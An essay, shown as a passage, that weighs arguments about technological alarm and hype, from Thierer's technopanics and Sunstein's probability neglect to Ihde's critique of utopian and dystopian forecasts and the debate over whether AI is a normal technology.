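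Even so, Amodei expects AI to speed up biology enormously. He estimates that scientists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in the field. He thinks many of them could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, people would get the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

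McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei imagines, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning for a lifespan of 150, which is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. That is weak evidence, because most of the earlier gain came from saving children from disease, while another doubling would require slowing aging. Amodei acknowledges the difference but relies on the trend anyway.

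He is less sure that AI will end poverty, and he sees no strong reason to think that it will favor democracy. Unlike Andreessen, he accepts that the technology is dangerous. He says he talks so much about the risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future. Fear can motivate people, he writes, but "it's not enough: we need hope as well", a view Bloch would have shared. He returned to the dangers in a 2026 sequel. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries there that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. Later that year he called for a slower pace.

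Anyone who accepts both the benefits and the danger can compare them. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to 10 million deaths. If the feared catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million ÷ 8 billion). The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counted people who might live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

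When extinction is a real possibility, the lives lost by delaying a technology aren't enough to decide whether to delay it. Much depends on whether a delay would make anyone safer. It might not if, for instance, a more careful company stopped work while a less careful one carried on. But most technologies could not kill everyone. For those, the deaths and poverty that continue during a delay matter much more, and needless alarm can do a lot of harm.

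### How a fear becomes a law

In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Adam Thierer describes how he thinks needless alarms arise. Writing about the internet, he adapts the older idea of a moral panic, in which a society comes to see some group or habit as a threat to its values. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a technology, especially one that young people use.

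Thierer argues that a technopanic starts with an argument from fear. Someone describes a frightening outcome, claims that an action will cause it, and concludes that people should not take that action. For example, a campaigner might say that violent video games make children violent, so children should not play them. Thierer objects that researchers still dispute whether the games have that effect. A violent child may be violent for other reasons, such as a bad home, and many children play the games without harm. Even if the games do affect some children, parents can supervise what their own children play without a general ban.

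The next step is threat inflation, a term Thierer borrows from foreign policy scholars for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. People who want new laws on computer security, for instance, warn of a "digital Pearl Harbor". Journalists report the most alarming claims because those attract readers, and politicians take them up to show that they care. Researchers who have found a problem get grants more easily than those who might find that there isn't one. After enough repetition, people treat the claim as common knowledge. They demand action, and a legislator proposes to restrict the technology until its makers can show that it is safe.

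In 2006, 410 members of the US House of Representatives voted to ban access to social networking sites in schools and libraries, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Two years earlier, privacy campaigners had tried to stop Gmail before its launch because Google planned to scan messages to choose advertisements. Legislators did not intervene, and by 2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail.

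Thierer gives six reasons why people exaggerate threats like these:

- Parents are anxious about their children and forget that they survived the media their own parents feared.
- People remember the past as better than it was.
- Bad news attracts attention and sells.
- Advocacy groups raise money by making a problem sound frightening, and companies stir up fears about their rivals.
- Some academics and intellectuals believe that they know how other people should live.
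- People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect, so they support censorship for other people's good.

Thierer adds that alarmists rarely face consequences for their mistakes. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation was buying control of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV in 2003, one critic called it a "Digital Death Star". Murdoch agreed to give up DirecTV three years later. Thierer thinks such mistakes harm the public, because people learn to suspect one another and ignore warnings, and they overlook more serious dangers while they worry about trivial ones.

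The six reasons show why someone might exaggerate a danger, but they can't show that a particular danger is small. A charity that raises money by warning about child abuse may still be right about it. The same reasoning applies to reassurance, since companies and investors gain from making a product sound safe. Thierer calls arguments from fear fallacies, but a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or risk lung cancer is using the form he describes, and she is right because her premises are true.

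Some of his examples look weaker now. Gmail's popularity did not show that its critics were wrong about privacy, and in 2017 Google stopped scanning personal messages to choose advertisements. That year the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine, shut down computers at companies around the world and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The attack was not on the scale of Pearl Harbor, but people who had warned about such attacks were not merely inflating a threat.

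### From prohibition to adaptation

Thierer, who doesn't claim that new technologies are harmless, arranges the possible responses to a risk from most to least restrictive. Prohibition suppresses the technology or information about it. Anticipatory regulation allows the technology but limits its use in advance, for example through licenses. Resilience means preparing people to cope, through education, labels and tools such as parental controls. Adaptation means letting people learn from experience and develop their own habits and norms.

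His example of adaptation is the hammer. People have smashed their fingers with hammers and occasionally murdered each other with them, yet no government licenses hammers or requires a course in using them. He puts uranium at the other extreme, and accepts that most citizens should not be free to own it because the possible loss of life is too great.

For most technologies in between, Thierer prefers resilience to regulation. He borrows his main argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who contrasted trial and error with "trial without error". If people must know how something will turn out before they try it, they can't try anything new, and existing hazards remain. People who experiment on a small scale fail often but learn from it. Thierer also points out that a family can keep a device out of its home without stopping anyone else from learning about it, whereas a national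 ban stops everyone.

Trial and error works when people can see a mistake and recover from it. They can do both with most mistakes involving a social network or an email service, although a child abused by a stranger may not recover. Mistakes with explosive or infectious things are harder to recover from. Thierer recognizes this about uranium, so he and Jonas disagree partly about which technologies are like uranium and which are like hammers.

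In his more recent work for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer treats AI as a technology that people can mostly learn to manage by using it. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he opposed giving a global authority control over AI research, arguing that it would probably fail and that enforcing its rules would require dangerous levels of surveillance. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which legislators would hold off on new AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

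Even people who fear AI have reason to take the argument about surveillance seriously, because a government that can inspect every computer is itself dangerous. This is a version of Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks too. But it is an objection to one precaution and does not show that the risks of AI are imaginary.

### When people ignore the odds

Sunstein's work on probability neglect, the habit of overlooking how likely a bad outcome is, gives critics of alarm a better reason than greed or nostalgia to think that frightened people choose badly. He relies on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some students how much they would pay to avoid losing 20 dollars, and others how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. In each group, some students were told the chance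 was 1 percent and others 99 percent. The typical student would pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and 18 dollars to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the figures were 7 dollars and 10 dollars.

Making the risk 99 times as likely multiplied what people would pay to avoid it by 18 when only money was at stake, but raised it by less than 50% when the outcome was a shock. In a similar study, Sunstein asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. Those who read that the risk was one in 100,000 offered more than those who read that it was one in a million, but far less than ten times as much.

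If most people think this way, a campaigner who describes a disaster vividly can win support for expensive measures against a tiny risk. Frightened people can also put themselves in greater danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year.

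However, people who ignore the odds can also do too little. In the experiment, students offered only 3 dollars more to avoid an almost certain shock than to avoid an unlikely one. Someone with that habit will do too much to prevent a remote disaster and then fail to react as it becomes likely. Experiments on probability neglect are a good reason to ask for a probability when anyone describes a catastrophe, but they don't show whether that probability is low.

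### Starting again with each new medium

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies digital technology, begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with Preston's study because it closely resembles later research on television, video games and smartphones. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolls back down before he reaches the top.

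In Orben's account, the cycle begins when a new medium spreads among the young and adults start to worry about it. Politicians respond to the worry, but they lack evidence, so they turn to scientists and pay for research. The scientists have few general theories about how media affect people, and they treat the new device as a separate subject, so they have to start with basic questions, such as how to measure its use and whether heavy users are less happy. Good answers take years. By the time researchers begin to agree, children and public attention have moved on to something else, and the work starts again with the basics.

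Thierer argues that panics fade because people get used to a technology or find something new to worry about. Orben shows how a panic can also fade without anyone finding out whether it was justified, which Thierer's account leaves out. She blames the way scientists work as well as the public, and she wants scientists to build on earlier findings and produce useful evidence sooner.

Some of that evidence supports the critics of alarm. Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. An average that small can still hide serious harm to a few, and a correlation doesn't establish cause. A medium that did harm children would also set off the same cycle. Adults' past worries about radio are therefore a reason to check the evidence on smartphones,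 but they can't show whether smartphones are harmful.

### Counting false alarms

A better test of the case against alarm is how often precautions have turned out to be unnecessary. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for cases that critics had called false alarms, and interviewed experts on regulation. They collected 88 cases and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. Hansen and Tickner explain how they reached that number in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), an updated account published by the European Environment Agency.

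They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later research had established with high confidence (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and, if there were neither, at scientific journals. They sorted the cases as follows.

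| Verdict | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of cases) | There was a hazard, and people or the environment faced it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" (about a third) | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm, but no government acted | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
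| Risk defined too narrowly | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | Removing one risk would have created another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm (four cases) | A government acted against a risk that did not exist | Saccharin |

In one of the four genuine cases, US officials in 1971 expected a corn disease to return and had farmers plant more corn than needed. In another, the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because officials wrongly believed it caused cancer in people. American regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

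The most expensive mistake of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of swine flu and one died. The strain resembled the flu that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines and decided to immunize all 200 million Americans. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine and some people died as a result of the program.

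Ford's decision was more reasonable than it looks now. Scientists believed that every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic, and the 1957 epidemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost 7 billion dollars. On financial grounds alone, a 135 million dollar program was worthwhile if it had about a 2 percent chance of preventing another epidemic like that. The officials' real failure may have been ignoring a cheaper precaution. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but according to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea.

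The result of four out of 88 is less damaging to critics of alarm than it sounds, because it depends on how a false alarm is defined. The MMR vaccine doesn't count, because health agencies kept recommending it throughout the scare. Yet frightened parents in Britain refused it for their children, which is the kind of harm these critics have in mind. The count therefore includes only overreactions by governments and leaves out the effects of a false alarm on the people who believe it.

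Critics also say that fear after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident stopped Americans from building reactors and left them dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that orders for new reactors had begun to fall before the accident, mainly because of their cost, and that radioactive waste was another reason for concern. These are fair points, but they don't settle whether the public's fear of accidents was excessive.

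Cox (2007) makes a more damaging objection in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that Hansen and colleagues labeled many uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm. He says they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, and at other times mistook a statistical association for a cause. Anyone using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many.

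The total of four could also rise as the uncertain cases are resolved. It would exceed thirty if all of them turned out to be false alarms and governments had acted on every one. Since the 2013 account, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization and published in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Mistaken bans are also hard to discover, because they prevent the use that would show a product is safe. When a dangerous product stays in use, injuries eventually provide evidence against it.

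Still, Hansen and colleagues took their 88 cases from critics who had looked for the most foolish alarms they could find, not from a random sample. Even so, about a third of those alarms concerned dangers that Hansen and Tickner considered real. Cox would dispute some of these, but acid rain did damage spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although two books on the critics' side had described it as little or no threat to American forests. The lists therefore don't support the claim that most alarms are false. The figure of four in 88 also doesn't show how often precaution fails in general, since nobody has counted all the precautions that governments have taken.

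### A risk that could happen only once

Thierer and others also argue against warnings of catastrophe by pointing to past scares that society survived. In a 2014 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *Regarding the Use of Apocalyptic Rhetoric in Policy Debates*, Thierer endorses an essay by the scientists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale and the philosopher Don Howard. The three defend "gain-of-function" experiments, in which researchers give a flu virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it. They accept that there is some chance that such a virus would escape and cause an epidemic. But they complain of an "apocalyptic fallacy", in which someone describes a consequence so terrible that any probability above zero seems reason enough to forbid the research.

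The three authors remind readers that people once feared genetic engineering and the Large Hadron Collider, a huge machine for smashing particles together, and "we are still here". That is true, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If humanity had faced 88 independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the 88th power, or about 41 percent. A long run of survival is therefore compatible with dangers that almost everyone would call intolerable. The real alarms were also mostly about things like saccharin, which never threatened the species, so surviving them is even weaker evidence that we would survive something that might.

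Extinction poses a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to look back on a record that included it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name, and argue that it leads people to underestimate how often such disasters occur. Other philosophers dispute how much the effect should change anyone's estimate. But even if survival counts fully as evidence, 88 escapes would prove little, as the arithmetic above shows.

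Physicists had a much better reason for trusting the collider. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the machine can produce, have been striking the Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years, and those bodies have survived. This argument addresses the specific danger people feared, and physicists could make it before anyone switched the machine on. Casadevall and his coauthors ask for objective numbers of this kind, and they are right to insist on them where they exist. But such numbers may not exist for a technology with no natural precedent, and a rule that ignored every danger without a measured probability would ignore the dangers that nobody would survive to learn from.

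If forecasters have often predicted disaster on thin evidence and been wrong, it makes sense to trust the next such forecast less, though how much less depends on whether it rests on the same sort of reasoning. A campaigner's past exaggerations about the dangers of comic books are a reason to doubt his other warnings, but not those of an engineer who has tested a reactor and found a fault in its cooling system.

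## Ihde's case against both utopia and dystopia

Jonas and Thierer disagree about which forecasts to believe, but Don Ihde (1934–2024) doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects well enough to predict either utopia or dystopia.

Ihde did not dislike machines, but he set out to avoid both utopian and dystopian views of technology. In *Tecnologia e o Mundo da Vida*, the Brazilian edition of his 1990 book *Technology and the Lifeworld*, he recalls his childhood on a Kansas farm, where he and his brother designed a machine to lift bales onto a wagon because they disliked doing it by hand. He also describes two trips he made in 1982. In Bogotá, he found that many people saw science and technology as a threat to local values and customs. In South Africa later that year, where the theme of his conference was "Technology and Utopia", many people in technical fields saw technology as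 a way to leap into the next century.

### Multistability and the designer fallacy

Ihde's main argument is that no technology has a single use or meaning. Any technology can settle into several, and its designers do not determine which. He calls this multistability. In *Technology and prognostic predicaments*, Ihde (1999) gives the example of a hammer, which is designed to drive nails, though the design cannot stop people from using it as a paperweight, displaying it as art or killing someone with it.

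Ihde uses the term "designer fallacy" for the mistake of expecting a technology to do what its designers intended. He adapts the name from literary criticism, where the "intentional fallacy" is the mistake of thinking that a poem means only what its author intended. Following the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, he says that inventors first designed the typewriter to help people with poor sight. He adds that the telephone began as a sort of hearing aid. Both uses became marginal once offices adopted the machines.

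The history of the telephone is more complicated than that. Alexander Graham Bell taught deaf pupils, but his backers were paying him to find a way to send several telegrams along one wire at once. This supports Ihde's point just as well, because nobody was trying to invent a device for chatting with friends. Ihde saw the uses of email change in a similar way at his own university. Staff first used it to send memoranda, then to avoid missing each other's phone calls, and soon people were using it to send chain letters and spread viruses.

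Ihde thinks each technology makes some developments more likely and rules out others, so multistability does not mean that technology is neutral or equally suited to any purpose. People used lenses to make both telescopes and microscopes, but astronomers needed other instruments to detect radio waves.

Ihde doesn't explain how to tell how wide a technology's range of possibilities is, and his example of the hammer makes the range look wider than it sometimes is. A hydrogen bomb can be a deterrent, a bargaining chip or a museum exhibit, but there is little doubt that detonating one over a city would devastate it.

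### Why forecasts fail

Even when people use a technology as its designers intended, it can have effects that nobody planned. Ihde takes one example from Edward Tenner's book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). Over three years, automatic security systems in Philadelphia made 157,000 calls to the police, and only 3,000 were genuine. The false alarms took up the equivalent of 58 full-time officers, so devices bought to prevent crime may have increased it elsewhere.

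Ihde's most disturbing example comes from Bettyann Kevles's history of medical imaging, *Naked to the Bone* (1997). Doctors took up X-rays very quickly after 1896, although some early images took up to 70 minutes to expose. Some doctors used long exposures to treat acne. By 1911 there were documented cases of burns, cancers and deaths. When chicken was served at a meeting of radiologists in 1920, almost nobody at the table could cut it because nearly all of them had lost at least one hand.

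Ihde concludes that philosophers of technology face an antinomy, a conflict between two claims that both seem right. People ask philosophers how society should handle a new technology, and a useful answer depends on predicting what the technology will do. But attempts to predict this fail because the technology has many possible uses and side effects. Rosenberger, reviewing a later book by Ihde, notes that designers and the philosophers who work with them still have a duty to forecast as well as they can.

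Most philosophers avoid the problem of forecasting because they get involved only after a technology has been developed. Ihde compares them to Ernest Hemingway, who served in the ambulance corps and picked up the casualties after other people had planned the battle. When kidney dialysis was new and scarce, for instance, hospitals asked philosophers and theologians to help decide which patients should get it. Ihde wants philosophers to join research teams much earlier, though he admits that forecasting is hardest then.

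Ihde finds one model among the Amish, a religious community in North America that avoids most modern technology. Before accepting anything new, they ask whether it will support or erode their community's values. They exclude television but have allowed in-line skates, which serve much the same purpose as a scooter. Answering that question requires some foresight, but much less than predicting everything skates might lead to. It also requires people to agree on what they value, which a small religious community can do more easily than a country.

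### Technology as magic

In *H-: Of Which Human Are We Post?*, an essay for Metanexus (2008), Ihde asks why people keep expecting so much of technology. He thinks the wishes are ancient and only their form has changed. People once told stories about flying carpets and capes of invisibility, and now they tell stories about warp speed and electronic shields. In both, the wish comes true without side effects. He uses the term "technofantasy" for the modern wish to have a technology's benefits without trade-offs.

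Real technologies always have trade-offs. Steroids build muscle but increase the risk of heart problems. Artificial joints wear out, and surgeons have to cut away more bone each time they replace one. Ihde's own digital hearing aids could not filter out the noise of a bar, and music never sounded the way he remembered it. He thinks people contradict themselves by wanting the power a machine gives them without noticing the machine at all.

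Francis Bacon, whose *New Atlantis* was an early hopeful story about science, used the word "idols" for common errors of thought. Ihde adds four of his own, including the idols of Paradise and Prediction. The idol of Paradise is the belief that a technology will bring benefits without drawbacks, as when people promised almost free nuclear power and forgot about safety, security and waste. The idol of Prediction is trust in confident forecasts, such as the claim that atomic cars would travel 500,000 miles without refueling.

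Ihde thinks dystopian predictions are technofantasies too, even though nobody wishes for ruin. Someone who predicts that AI will free everyone from drudgery and someone who predicts that it will make everyone destitute both treat one possible outcome as settled. They leave out what employers, voters and workers might do.

Ihde supports his case against dystopia with fewer examples than his case against utopia. Nearly all his examples are of hopes that failed, or of experts who wrongly said something was impossible. The main mistaken fear he mentions is the nineteenth-century worry that trains would go fast enough to damage passengers' hearts.

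Ihde had also accepted earlier, in *Philosophy of Technology, 1975-1995* (1995), that fear of technology could be reasonable. During the Cold War, American children had practiced hiding under their desks from nuclear attack. He called the technophobia of those years "not unjustified" because the weapons and heavy industries of the time threatened whole civilizations. The public mood changed after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Children sat at computers instead, and people talked about the internet and technology stocks. Biologists identified two breast cancer genes, and a cure seemed near. Ihde suspected that the new enthusiasm was as naive and overstated as the old gloom, and he asked philosophers for balance.

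The public mood had changed more than the danger. In 1995 the United States and Russia together still had well over 20,000 nuclear warheads, but people saw computers every day and hardly ever saw a missile. If fear was justified during the Cold War, a balanced account of nuclear weapons still had to be frightening.

### Four rules for people who cannot predict

Ihde did not want to give up on forecasting, because he thought that would leave developers free to build whatever they liked. In 1999 Ihde therefore proposed four practical rules:

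- Avoid utopian and dystopian conclusions.
- If any harm begins to appear, amplify the signs, investigate immediately and "err on the side of early caution".
- Keep alternatives open by developing several technologies for the same purpose.
- Test a technology with people who are not experts and who differ from one another.

A hospital could apply these rules to the hypothetical breast scanner that the enthusiast and the critic described. Its managers would avoid announcing either the end of late diagnosis or the rule of machines. If one clinic noticed that the scanner was missing tumors in younger women, they would immediately look for the same problem everywhere, without waiting for a national study. They would keep enough radiologists in practice to do the work without the scanner. Before buying it, they would try it in a small rural clinic as well as in the teaching hospital where its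 makers had tested it.

Early warning is an important part of the second rule. Kasperson and colleagues described how society amplifies some risks without anyone planning it, but Ihde wants people to do this deliberately. Doctors noticed X-ray burns very early, for example, and knew that lead blocks the rays, yet technicians waited years for lead shields. King James I complained about tobacco's harms in the early 1600s, and Ihde points out that it still had no safety standard almost four centuries later.

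Ihde also denies that predicting side effects is dystopian in itself. Experience shows that anything that acts on the body is likely to have some. Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, once assured him that ultrasound scans were bound to be harmless. Ihde later sent him a report of a Japanese study suggesting that frequently repeated scans affect a fetus's nervous system. Later research has not confirmed any harm from ordinary scans in pregnancy. Doctors who had stopped using them to avoid this unconfirmed harm would have missed real problems, so early caution has risks too.

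Like Thierer's trial and error, the rule works only for harms that people can notice and survive, such as those from X-rays. It does little about the late or unrepeatable harms that worried Jonas. Keeping alternatives open helps more, because a society with several sources of energy can give one up if it turns out to be dangerous.

Ihde's treatment of climate change shows that someone can reject dystopian conclusions and still take an alarm seriously. In *Whole Earth Measurements*, Ihde (1996) asked how anyone could know that human activity was warming the planet. He noted that there were too few thermometers and that a few decades of readings are very short compared with the cycle of ice ages. He looked for the answer in better instruments, including satellites, rather than in a general verdict on modern technology.

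Ihde also rejected nostalgia. Jonas's teacher Heidegger admired the Greek temple as a work that lets the earth show itself. Ihde replied that the temple is evidence of deforestation, because Greek builders first worked in wood and later carved stone copies of the old wooden pegs. Measurements since 1996 have removed most of the doubt about the climate. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it unequivocal that human influence had warmed the planet, so anyone who followed Ihde's method would now have good reason to be alarmed.

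### What Ihde did and did not say about Jonas

Ihde admired Jonas. *Technology and the human* (Ihde, 1979), a chapter about Jonas in *Technics and Praxis*, begins by placing him among the pioneers of the philosophy of technology. The book came out in the same year as the German edition of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, so the chapter is unlikely to be a reply to Jonas's mature heuristics of fear. Ihde's essays of 1995, 1999 and 2008 do not answer Jonas's case for fear either. In 1995 Ihde worried that his colleagues were still repeating the gloomy themes of Jacques Ellul, Heidegger and Herbert Marcuse, but he did not list Jonas with them.

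Other philosophers have been more critical of Jonas. Carvalho (2020), in *Hans Jonas e o giro empírico da filosofia da tecnologia*, discusses the "empirical turn", a movement of philosophers, Ihde among them, who prefer studying particular technologies to judging Technology as a whole. Hans Achterhuis, who gave the movement its name, counts Jonas among the older thinkers who offered only limits and prohibitions. He quotes an interview in which Jonas, asked what research he would recommend to scientists, admitted that he was not prepared for the question and had so far mostly looked for places to say no or urge caution.

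Carvalho thinks the criticism is partly unfair, because Jonas also believed that people could turn technology to better ends. He suggests that the heuristics of fear could connect the two philosophers, since imagining what a device might destroy helps identify what its designers are responsible for. This would suit Ihde's wish to have philosophers on research teams. A team that imagines the worst use of its device can still change the design, without believing that the worst will happen.

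### From hype to cynicism

Ihde's account of hype suggests that it can lead to cynicism, a settled distrust of those who speak for a technology. Promoters describe a technology as if it had no drawbacks. People believe them, and then the drawbacks appear. Because nobody had mentioned them, people conclude that the promoters were dishonest or foolish, and they stop believing what such people say about other technologies, even when it is true. If the promoters had promised less, people would have been disappointed only with that one product.

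In his essays of 1995, 1999 and 2008, Ihde objects that hype hides trade-offs. He does not argue there that it destroys trust. That argument holds only if people remember the promise, notice that nobody kept it, blame the speaker rather than bad luck, and extend that blame to others. People forget most forecasts, so the first condition could easily fail.

### Does anyone believe in paradise?

Ihde's 2008 essay criticized transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. Max More, the philosopher who gave the word its modern sense, replied in *H+: True Transhumanism*, also for Metanexus (2009). He complains that Ihde names only three people, Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, and cites none of their works. More says transhumanists want continual improvement and do not expect perfection. He also thinks they write too much about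 runaway AI and other existential risks.

More is also right that Ihde made a statistical mistake. The historian David Nye had reported a survey of 1,500 predictions about future technologies from 1890 to 1940, of which fewer than a third came true. Ihde called this worse than tossing a coin, but a coin toss has only two possible outcomes, while technology can develop in countless ways. Picking the winner in a third of all twenty-horse races, for example, would be much better than chance.

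More adds that good forecasters describe several possible futures so that people can prepare for them, rather than trying to predict the one that will happen. When the uncertainty is greatest, they look for strategies that would work in most of those futures. This is close to Ihde's rule about keeping alternatives open. Ihde was not always so skeptical of forecasts. In the preface to the Brazilian edition of his 1990 book, he says he is proud of how well its predictions turned out.

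The philosopher Russell Blackford was milder in a comment for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He agrees that technologies involve trade-offs, are put to unexpected uses and are unpredictable, but considers these points familiar. He grants that some transhumanists need reminding of them. He objects to the hostile language about idols and arrogance, and he denies that any of this is a reason to stop trying to improve human abilities.

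More and Blackford show that the idol of Paradise describes careful transhumanists poorly. It fits promoters such as Andreessen better. The term "technofantasy" is most useful for describing any talk that ignores or dismisses trade-offs, rather than the beliefs of a particular movement.

### Humans plus machines

Ihde's views on whether machines will replace people are less convincing today. In the Metanexus essay he describes a neighbor in Vermont who cleared trees in a few days with an excavator and other large machines. He imagines that a century earlier the job would have taken a gang of men with horses and handsaws about a month. He concludes that the machines changed the nature of the task rather than replacing the humans, but they left only one man with work that would once have employed the whole gang.

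Ihde says something similar about chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer, which he calls "Big Blue", beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ihde objects that programmers had written the software and adjusted it between games, so Kasparov lost to a team of people and a machine. In his view, machines could replace humans only if people were stupid enough to worship the idols they had made.

Chess has since become a poor example for him. For some years after 1997, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the human partner added almost nothing. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Ihde could reply that people built AlphaZero too, but people build every machine, so on that view no machine could ever replace anyone. Workers who are about to lose their jobs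 want to know whether their employer still needs a person to do the work.

In 2008 Ihde said he would cheer if a computer could do his whole tax return. He had to organize the data himself, and his adviser then used software to try about seven versions. By 2026 AI agents can attempt much of that sort of work, and people let them write and test programs for hours before checking the result. Whether AI will replace people in particular jobs is now a practical question that can't be settled by calling replacement a fantasy. This does not prove that AI will replace people in general, and agents still make mistakes that a person has to catch.

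Ihde's own list of failed predictions should have made him more careful, because it includes two that underestimated machines. Lord Kelvin said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and a computer executive said in 1977 that he saw no reason for anyone to want a computer at home. Ihde had also conceded in 1999 that his friend, the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, had in effect predicted that nobody could build a machine like Deep Blue.

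### When "if" disappears

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related criticism of both sides in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). He was writing about nanotechnology, which works with matter on the scale of atoms, and about claims that it would transform the human body. He noticed that people often begin with a remote possibility and then treat it as a fact that demands action now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer aging, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder, but this doesn't justify accusing anyone who doubts the research of being complicit in murder. Andreessen makes the same jump when he claims that slowing AI is a form of murder.

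Opponents of a technology do this too, for example when they demand an immediate ban on mind-reading devices that nobody knows how to build. Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies already in use.

Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that speculation is not the real issue. If ethicists discussed only what already exists or is very likely, scientists would get no guidance about where their research might lead. She thinks people should focus on whatever matters most, even if it is unlikely. For instance, a small chance of a deadly epidemic deserves more thought than a near certainty that a new phone will annoy people.

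Roache is right that likelihood alone should not decide what people think about. But her reply does not excuse the mistake Nordmann found, because a person can study a remote danger carefully and still remember that it is remote. The harder problem is deciding which dangers are remote. In 2007, a computer that could converse on almost any subject would have seemed to many people like one of Nordmann's incredible futures. Fifteen years later, anyone with an internet connection could use one.

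### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a view much like Ihde's to AI. They reject the utopian and dystopian pictures because both treat AI as something like a new species, which might soon become superintelligent and act on its own. They instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools people could control.

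Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about speed. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Progress at the first stage can be very fast while the last stage takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Like Thierer, they prefer resilience to attempts to keep the technology in a few hands.

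Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that has published a detailed scenario of AI becoming superhuman within a few years, answered in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They point out that doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. They add that slow public adoption matters less if AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research, because the systems could then improve quickly while hospitals were still deciding what to buy. They also object, much as Roache does, to treating a danger as less important because it is speculative.

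Later in 2025, members of the two camps published a joint article in Asterisk magazine listing what they agreed on. They agreed that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree mostly about whether and when such systems will exist. Electricity is a weak guide to that question because nobody could use a dynamo to design a better one.

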